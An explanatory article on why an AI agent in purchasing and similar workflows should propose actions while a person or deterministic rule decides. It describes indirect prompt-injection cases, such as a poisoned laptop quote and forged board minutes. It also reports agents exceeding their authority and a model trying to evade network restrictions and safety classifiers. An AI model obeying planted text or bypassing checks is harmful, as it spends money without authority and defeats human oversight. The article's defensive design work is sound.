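# Designing purchasing and other authority-sensitive workflows so that an AI system does not make the final decision

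## Why a language model should not have the last word

Businesses now use language models, which are systems trained to continue text, for clerical work such as reading suppliers' quotes, drafting purchase orders, handling refunds and changing account records. Much of this work is part of authority-sensitive workflows, in which only certain people may take steps such as paying, refunding, granting access or signing. A model in one of these workflows reads text that outsiders wrote, and that text can steer what the model does next. Many security researchers therefore advise letting the model propose a step but leaving the decision to a person or a fixed rule.

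### From text to action

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are functions in other software that can, for example, open an attachment, look up a supplier or issue an order. The developers describe each function in the model's input. The model sometimes produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies values for it. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent in which the model turns a natural-language request into a plan and tools carry out the plan.

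After a few rounds, the model's input contains the developers' standing instructions, the employee's request and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts each next token from those before it. Developers can label the different parts and train the model to give their own text more weight than a supplier's. Both measures help, but neither creates a boundary between the parts, because the labels are themselves text and the training only changes how likely each continuation is.

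In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed-in values to the database separately, so that it can never run a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because nothing inside the model separates data from instructions.

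### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is using the system, such as a customer at an automated refund desk. It is indirect when the text is in a document, web page or message that the model reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as a third party, "not the user nor the AI", misleading the model. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and if the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction.

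Purchasing mostly faces indirect prompt injection. Quotes, invoices, product pages and supplier emails are untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. An agent that follows such text can take actions unrelated to its task. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

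The planted text does not have to look hostile. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI read like routine correspondence about a staff restructuring, and it worked in 50% of tests. Filters for malicious text usually miss such messages because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

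Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that designers can make the confusion rarer and less damaging but cannot remove it. The worst case of an injection is therefore whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

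### The laptop order

Suppose a firm has three quotes for 40 laptops and a budget of $50,000, or $1,250 per laptop. Its purchasing assistant is a language-model agent that can open the quotes, issue purchase orders, schedule payments and edit the vendor master record, which holds each supplier's details, including the bank account to be paid. One quote includes a request, addressed to the model, to order 400 laptops and send the payment to a new account.

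The employee who asked for the laptops may never see that passage. If the model follows it, the order system receives a well-formed request from a login with permission to order, and nothing in the request shows where the number 400 came from. At $1,250 each, 400 laptops cost $500,000. The author of the passage had no right to spend the firm's money, but the assistant did, and in this set-up only the model's tendency to ignore the passage can prevent the payment.

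### How often current models give way

Figures for that tendency depend heavily on how hard the tester tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden output). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically replayed a fixed list of known attacks or used weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, both programs and people, who revised each attempt based on the result of the last.

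Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. One, a model trained to disregard injected instructions, let through 2% of attacks on the static version of AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks, but 96% once the attacker adapted. Four of the defences were separate detector programs that screen text before or after the model. Attackers got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario.

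That work is a year old, and newer models resist attacks far better, so it is more useful as evidence about testing than about the models now on sale. It still shows why a reader of any 2026 figure needs to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacks changed in response to the target.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes two tests of how well the model resists attacks. The first came from the security firm Gray Swan, working with British and American government institutes and several developers. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where success meant an irreversible harm, such as destroyed data or an unintended payment. The testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models and replayed them as a fixed set. The second test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that had refined its attacks against earlier models on 40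 coding scenarios. It then made 200 attempts at each scenario against Claude Opus 5. Shade is stronger than a fixed set of attacks but weaker than an attacker who trains on the target model itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that learns to write injections by playing against defending models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports its results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers tests by the networking and security company Cisco on 15 closed models from five developers. Cisco's attackers continued the conversation after a refusal, which is closer to a supplier exchanging emails with an assistant than to a passage in a single quote. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for open models, which anyone may download.

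| Model | Attack | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed set, 1 attempt / 15 attempts | 0.2% / 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed set, 1 attempt / 15 attempts | 3.1% / 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
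| GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red, adaptive, indirect | 84% of scenarios | Help Net Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% of attempts | Help Net Security |
| 15 closed models | Adaptive conversation | 7.89% to 88.30% | SC Media |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Fixed set (AgentDojo), no added defence | 49% | Le and colleagues |

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the model. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, an attacker given 15 attempts from the fixed set succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna, the weakest of the three variants on this test. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse still on tasks in customer-relationship software, where Le and colleagues found that about 87% of indirect injections succeeded. Anthropic's comparisons call for caution because it is reporting on its competitors. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their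 public services, which may have had some.

For a firm whose assistant reads supplier quotes, the relevant results are those for indirect injections. The 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol covers direct injections. For the same model, Help Net Security reports accuracy above 97% on several indirect benchmarks, which can mean two or three failures in a hundred. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondary report on OpenAI's later model, gives a similar gap, with 99.99% robustness to direct attacks.

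A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks should not reassure buyers much. Le and colleagues found near-zero rates on static tests for two open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against the undefended models up to 30% and 28% of the time, respectively. Jailbreaks are different from injections, but Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap between static and adaptive attacks. Buyers also have trouble comparing developers' published results. VentureBeat found that the four largest American developers' disclosures measure different things; Meta, for instance, publishes scores for its separate guardrails. PromptArmor claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built on business tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider, but it is a security vendor with an interest in that finding.

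### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each injection attempt against a model succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 0.5% success rate per attempt who can try 200 times therefore has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

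Real attempts are not independent. At the Shade results' rate of 0.56% per attempt, the formula predicts a breach in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but Anthropic counted 13. Roughly 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in those 13 scenarios, where the success rate averaged about 1.7%. With an earlier model, too, the chance of a breach rose more slowly over repeated attempts than independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, whereas independent attempts would give about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

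The 63% from the formula is therefore best treated as an upper limit for a typical workflow when only the average rate is known. But a firm cannot tell from the average whether its process resembles the 13 scenarios or the 27. At a success rate of 1.7% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 40 attempts.

Any document a purchasing assistant receives can be an attempted attack. A supplier may send revised quotes, and a fraudster may send the same file to hundreds of firms and need only one to pay. Anthropic points out that its test favours the attacker, since outsiders rarely know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair point for a firm that keeps and reads its logs. The size of the loss also matters. If a single poisoned quote has a 0.5% chance of producing an unrecoverable $500,000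 order, its expected cost is $2,500, or 5% of the laptop budget.

### Whether better models will remove the need

One might reply that this problem is temporary. Attacks are indeed succeeding less often. Shade's success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. OpenAI trains its new models on GPT-Red's attacks, and Help Net Security reports one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct-injection test as its best model had four months earlier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If the rate reaches zero everywhere, outside checks would seem unnecessary.

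That zero, however, applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, and Anthropic runs extra safeguards in many of its products. In the coding tests, the number of breached scenarios fell from 13 to 4 when Anthropic switched on probes, safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Much of the protection therefore comes from checks outside the model, and accepting the objection would mean dropping them.

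People who work closely on prompt injection do not expect to eliminate it. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. David C expects that it may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reliable guarantees are unlikely for general-purpose agents as long as the agents and their defences rely on the current class of models. A new kind of model could prove these forecasts wrong. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would, but concedes that using one is not always feasible or affordable. More training does not reliably help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding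 the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may repeat one attack many times.

The objection has a second weakness, which is that models make mistakes even without injection. Anthropic found what it calls a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. The model also invented factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught occasional attempts by the model, with no attacker involved, to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in order to complete the user's task. These attempts appeared in under 0.01% of monitored completions.

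The laptop order is for 400 instead of 40 because of an extra zero. A rule that compares the order quantity with the quantity the employee requested stops the order whether the zero came from a hostile passage or a mistake. The rule also keeps working when the firm changes models.

Firms already limit their own staff's authority in this way. OpenAI compares the model to a support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules, expects some customers to lie, and uses its systems to cap what any one customer can receive. OpenAI advises anyone connecting a model to a business application to ask what controls would apply to a human in the same job, and to build those.

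Checks take time and money, and many of an assistant's tasks don't need them. If it sorts three quotes by price and gets the order wrong, someone can sort them again. A check outside the model should be reserved for consequential actions, which are those that move money, bind the organisation, change someone's rights or access, or disclose data.

### Who the final decision maker is

The final decision maker for any such action is the person or rule that can stop it and whose approval it needs to go ahead. Both conditions depend on what the systems permit, so a written policy alone does not meet either one.

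Suppose the firm's policy names the head of procurement as approver for every computer purchase, but the assistant's login can issue orders directly and she only receives a copy by email. By the time she reads about the 400 laptops and objects, the supplier already has the order, so the model has made the final decision. The same problem occurs if the order waits for her but goes out automatically after 24 hours, because her absence then counts as consent.

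A person makes the final decision if the order system cannot send an order without her recorded acceptance and the assistant's login cannot record that acceptance. The model's output is then only a proposal, a set of fixed fields with no effect until she accepts it. A rule can fill the same role. For example, a deterministic check could block any order above $50,000. Such a check is ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same inputs and does not use a language model. The firm can also require both her acceptance and a pass from the check, so that either can stop the order.

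The firm can test who makes the final decision. In a test copy of the system, the assistant submits an order for 400 laptops, and the head of procurement refuses it. The assistant then submits another, and she does nothing. If either order is sent to a supplier, she is not the final decision maker, even if company policy gives her that role.

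## Trials and incidents in which a model controlled sales or purchases

Since 2025, several companies have let a language model run a small business or trade on someone's behalf, and have published what happened. When one of these agents lost money or broke a rule, the causes may have included the model's own poor judgement or hostile text, meaning messages or documents written to manipulate it. Either can do damage only if the process lets the model's output take effect. A firm depends on the model's developer to improve the model's judgement and resistance to manipulation, but it can change its own process.

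The few trials so far cannot show how often a purchasing assistant would fail in normal use, because failures get more coverage than uneventful orders and some testers removed safeguards or invited people to attack the agent. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or its partner Andon Labs, a startup that sets up businesses for AI agents to run. Both have a commercial interest in agents. The cases are most useful for tracing how a model's bad decision became a real loss.

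### Anthropic's office shop

*Project Vend*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the checkout prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack. To restock, it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler and filled the shelves.

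The model was instructed to make a profit but lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too. The model bought a large batch of metal cubes and, without researching prices, offered them for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value on Anthropic's chart, though Anthropic does not state the total loss. Customers also talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items. After one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

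The model also made mistakes that nobody had persuaded it to make. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a fictitious Andon Labs employee, and threatened to look for another restocking service when a real employee corrected it.

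Most of the customers were colleagues haggling for a bargain, so little of this involved hostile text in any strong sense. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. This led to losses because the model's prices went straight to the checkout without a check against cost. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, whoever had suggested the price.

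The model did some of the work well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Finding suppliers is a large part of what a firm would want from a purchasing assistant, and a mistake at that stage does not commit the firm to spending money.

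### A manager model and fixed procedures

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the shopkeeping model customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. The model could also create payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface, so the model had to go to a person before making a purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

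Anthropic also added a second model, named Seymour Cash, as manager. The manager set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many.

Discounts fell, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. A firm that tracked only discounts would have judged the manager a success. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

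Fixed procedures helped more. In the first trial, the model had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic later told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Quoted prices and waiting times increased but became realistic, and Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. However, the procedure was an instruction that the model could have skipped. Code that blocked any quote without a recorded supplier price would have given a firmer guarantee.

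The report cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Its employees also grew tired of pressing for deals, which made the shopkeeper's job easier.

Both models still agreed to things they should not have. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. On another occasion, an employee reported shoplifting, and the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, and the shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone.

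The models made these mistakes through poor judgement, and colleagues who happened to be following the conversation corrected them. Anthropic describes no required review of contracts or job offers. The human check applied to purchases, but a promise to a customer or new employee can also bind a business.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

Anthropic invited the *Wall Street Journal* to try the same system in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The machine had no sensors or locks, and Joanna Stern stocked it by hand, according to her article about the trial, which To Vima reprinted. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

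The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One tried to convince the model that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after they exchanged more than 140 messages, the model declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told the model to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

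After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager model. For a while the new version refused price cuts and special requests. Then one of the journalists gave the shopkeeper a forged company document and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper passed this on to the manager, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

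The forged minutes are the case closest to the poisoned laptop quote. Both are documents that an outsider could write, and both contain a false claim about what the model should do. The journalist had to present the minutes openly in a conversation, whereas a passage in a quote can work without anyone at the firm noticing it. The forgery worked because the models learned who was in charge from the same chat in which customers made requests, and could then change the prices themselves. If the checkout had accepted free pricing only from a named person's login, the minutes would not have changed any prices.

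The fault for the PlayStation 5 purchase lay partly outside the model. The console costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either the limit did not work or a person let the purchase through.

Anthropic's settings and the choice of testers both made failure more likely. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions the company offers its users. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the long conversations had filled the model's context window, the limited text it can take in at once, and made it lose track of its goals. The journalists were trying to break the system, as Anthropic had hoped they would. An ordinary office would probably have lost less, but a firm that buys from strangers cannot assume that all its customers and suppliers will act in good faith.

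### Shops and purchases in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses with newer models in charge. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, runs a gift shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Mona, an agent that first ran on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm and started with just over $21,000. In both businesses, human staff serve the customers while the agent handles ordering, prices and shifts.

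Neither business has reported a profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had just over $60,000 left after five months, having taken in about $20,000 and incurred about the same amount in model fees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, which is inconsistent with that balance; one of the two sources may have confused the money left with the money lost. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the agent buys. The agent priced at least one item poorly, offering a history book at $48 when the usual price was $25.

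*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the name of the agent, Luna, claims that Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment and changes to staff schedules, all without prior human approval. A model's description of its own work is weak evidence, but the claim is consistent with Luna having a payment card.

The café gives clearer evidence about purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Futurism also reports orders of 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others it had none because the agent had missed the bakery's deadline.

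Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributes the excess orders to the context window. Once an earlier order drops out of the model's input, the model no longer has a record of it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, although much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

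The mistakes came from the agent's poor judgement, not from an attacker, and its orders went to suppliers before anyone at the café had looked at them. One barista told the Swedish press that he worried about every delivery because he never knew what the agent had ordered. Ordinary code could have caught some of the mistakes by comparing each order with recent purchases and typical use. The egg order would have been harder to catch with a rule, since few firms would think to record that a café has no stove, but anyone who worked there would have noticed the mistake.

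According to the Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, the café spent about $38,000 against $9,000 in revenue while it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agent cut back its orders after a switch to GPT-5.5. The café is still not profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the model often costs as much as or more than the day's revenue.

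In a 2026 newsroom test, an agent resisted manipulation better than the one in the *Journal*'s test. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried out an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. It refused their requests for firearms and marijuana, among other things. It also rejected a letter that one editor had forged on hotel letterhead, which named senior colleagues and told the agent to treat the request as official. This result is more encouraging than the one with the forged board minutes, but the agent may have been refusing the goods rather than recognising the forgery. A forged letter asking for ordinary goods, such as 400 laptops, would have been a better test of whether it could recognise one.

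The same agent kept poor records. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived barely in time. The process relied on the agent's records, but a list of confirmed orders taken directly from the suppliers' systems would have exposed the errors days earlier.

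Petersson is more positive about simple businesses. He told *Fortune* that, after a year, he did not think humans could do much better at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion and gave no figures, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the shop's results improved over time. He also acknowledged that the agents do best with a single task and struggle with a hundred in parallel.

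### Agents that trade with each other

The best evidence of agents performing well comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In this December 2025 experiment, models acted for both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. An agent with a $100 budget then posted offers and haggled for each employee in a Slack channel. The agents never went back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

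The participants were largely satisfied. They rated the deals close to 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents occasionally did odd things. For example, one bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This let the researchers compare the prices the two models obtained for the same item.

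| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more with Opus than with Haiku |
| Price of the same item, Opus selling | $2.68 higher on average |
| Price of the same item, Opus buying | $2.45 lower on average |
| Average price, Opus selling to Opus | $18.63 |
| Average price, Opus selling to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Fairness rating of deals, Opus / Haiku | 4.05 / 4.06 |

These differences are large for a market in which the average price was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Participants' instructions mattered much less. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but once the researchers accounted for those participants' higher asking prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they sold or paid.

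The people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice that they were doing worse. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. An employee's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a firm's assistant negotiated a good price with a supplier's agent. The employee would need something to compare the price with, such as a competing quote or the price of the last order.

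These losses occurred because the weaker agents bargained less well and the process turned whatever they agreed to into a deal. None required hostile text or an obvious blunder. The conditions were also unusually friendly, since the participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap belongings and Anthropic did not set up the market to be adversarial. Anthropic adds that letting agents trade without sign-off does not reflect how it thinks firms should use them.

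### A dismissal at the San Francisco shop

Decisions about staff are also restricted to certain people. In August 2026, Andon Labs disclosed that its San Francisco shop had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web headlined its report *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), but the details in News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) suggest that the agent had a smaller role.

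The agent had written an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. The employee's lateness continued for months until Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. The agent then recommended "parting ways". Staff at Andon Labs, which formally employs everyone in the shop, reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Petersson said that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that the dismissal was warranted.

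The agent's output was therefore a proposal, and people at Andon Labs made the final decision. Their review could have stopped an unfair dismissal, but it could not make up for the agent's earlier failure to act, because they had nothing to review until the agent proposed something. The recommendation also followed a prompt from the company, so the people who approved the dismissal had helped to cause it.

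Other staffing decisions took effect without such a review. Entrepreneur reports that the agent approved every request for time off, including late requests that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Andon Labs has software that compares the agent's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when it breaks a rule, but an alert cannot undo the disclosure of a salary. According to etailment, the company has had to intervene several times because the agent did not reliably follow employment law.

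The agent was too accommodating when it approved the requests and careless when it posted the salary. Hostile text did not contribute to either action. A rule requiring at least one person on shift would have blocked the requests that closed the shop, and an agent without access to payroll data could not have posted the salary.

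## Finding the steps that need a check

The Stockholm café needed a check on orders to suppliers, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine needed one on price changes. A firm can find the steps that need a check in its own processes before it connects a model. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) recommends designing a process as if no AI existed, then adding a model only where understanding language is useful. Starting with the process makes the firm write down who may do what, which is easy to skip once someone has a working agent to demonstrate.

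### Mapping the purchase

A workflow map lists every step in order and records the answers to six questions about each one. What text would the model read? Who could have written it? What does the step change? Can the firm undo it, and how quickly? What is the largest possible loss? Who has the authority to take the step today? The staff who do the work and whoever manages the logins should answer the last question together, since habits and system permissions often differ from the written policy.

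For the laptop order, the map might look like this:

| Step | Text, and who could have written it | What it changes | Undoing it | Largest loss | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's message, plus any supplier email pasted into it | The quantity and budget that later steps rely on | Easy until the order goes out | The cost of a wrong order | The employee's manager |
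| Supplier choice | Quotes and product pages, from suppliers or anyone posing as one | Who gets the business | Easy until the order goes out | $50,000 if the supplier is fake | Buyer |
| Vendor master record | Emails and forms, from the supplier or someone using its mailbox | Where all later payments go | Minutes for the record, but money already sent may be gone | Everything paid to that supplier until someone notices | Finance staff who keep supplier records |
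| Purchase order | The request and the chosen quote | Commits the firm to buy | Days, if the supplier agrees to cancel | $500,000 for 400 laptops | Head of procurement |
| Receipt of goods | Delivery notes, from the supplier or courier | Confirms that the goods arrived | Easy until payment | $50,000 for laptops that never came | IT staff who count the boxes |
| Invoice | The invoice and emails about it, from the supplier or an impostor | The amount the firm accepts that it owes | Easy until payment | The invoice total | Accounts clerk |
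| Payment | The invoice and the stored bank account | Sends the money | Hours or days, if a bank can still freeze it | The whole payment | Two finance managers |

The purchase request can contain untrusted text even though an employee wrote it, because employees paste in supplier emails and links. Text in the firm's own systems can also be untrusted, for example when a supplier has typed its company description into an online registration form. A false goods receipt can release payment for goods that never arrived, even though the receipt is a clerical entry.

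The map should record each step's purpose as well as the systems it touches. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case.

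OpenAI also suggests comparing agents by their maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before another independent decision. On the map, this means following the steps forward until one requires such a decision. The laptop firm's assistant can edit a bank account, issue an order and schedule the payment without stopping. Its maximum completed effect is therefore a $500,000 payment to a stranger, even though the last column assigns those steps to different people. The firm should redraw the map whenever a tool changes, because a connection that can only read records today may be able to edit them after an update.

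### The controls that firms already use

Firms had to plan for clerks who might steal, make mistakes or believe a fraudster long before language models existed. Most of the controls they developed appear in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies. The current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026. According to *The Green Book*, GAO's web page for the standards, state agencies and nonprofit organisations may also adopt them, and a private firm can borrow from them freely.

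Separation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody controls all of it. One person authorises a purchase, another records it, and someone else reviews it or handles the goods. This prevents a dishonest clerk from inventing a supplier, ordering from it and paying it. The laptop firm formally divides the work this way, but the assistant's login covers several of these roles. Giving each step to a separate agent would restore only part of the protection if all the agents ran on the same model. In Anthropic's office shop, the manager model shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

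Written limits of authority set out who may commit the firm, to what and for how much. They stop an employee from agreeing to something too large or outside the job, even if a salesperson was very persuasive. Under GAO's standards, management can communicate the limits by assigning capabilities to a person's login. For this to work, an AI agent needs its own login, because if it uses the head of procurement's login, it has her limits too.

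Two-person approval protects against one person's error or dishonesty. GAO describes a version called multilevel authorization, in which management requires several levels or units to approve riskier transactions. But the second person adds little if she sees only the first person's summary.

When a message asks the firm to change a supplier's bank details, an employee can guard against impostors by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had, not one in the message. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) collects cases from finance professionals, including several in which staff skipped this call or accepted confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. In another case, a phone call seemed to confirm altered bank details, and the fraud was discovered only after inconsistencies emerged and someone contacted the real client.

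GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, which discover a problem after it has occurred. Prevention generally costs less and works well against fraud, while detection helps only if someone can act in time. Sending the head of procurement copies of orders, without requiring approval, is a detective control. It might let the firm avoid 360 surplus laptops, but it probably wouldn't let the firm reverse a completed payment.

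### Why a bank account can matter more than a large order

Criminals already target supplier records without any help from AI. In business email compromise, they pose as a supplier or manager, sometimes from a mailbox they have broken into, and ask for a payment or a change of bank details. AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations in a survey of 465 treasury practitioners experienced it in 2025. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 63%. Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2025) reports that 45% of respondents to the survey covering 2024 cited fraudsters posing as vendors, up 11 percentage points from the year before. The surveys cover attempts as well as successful frauds, so these percentages do not show how many firms lost money.

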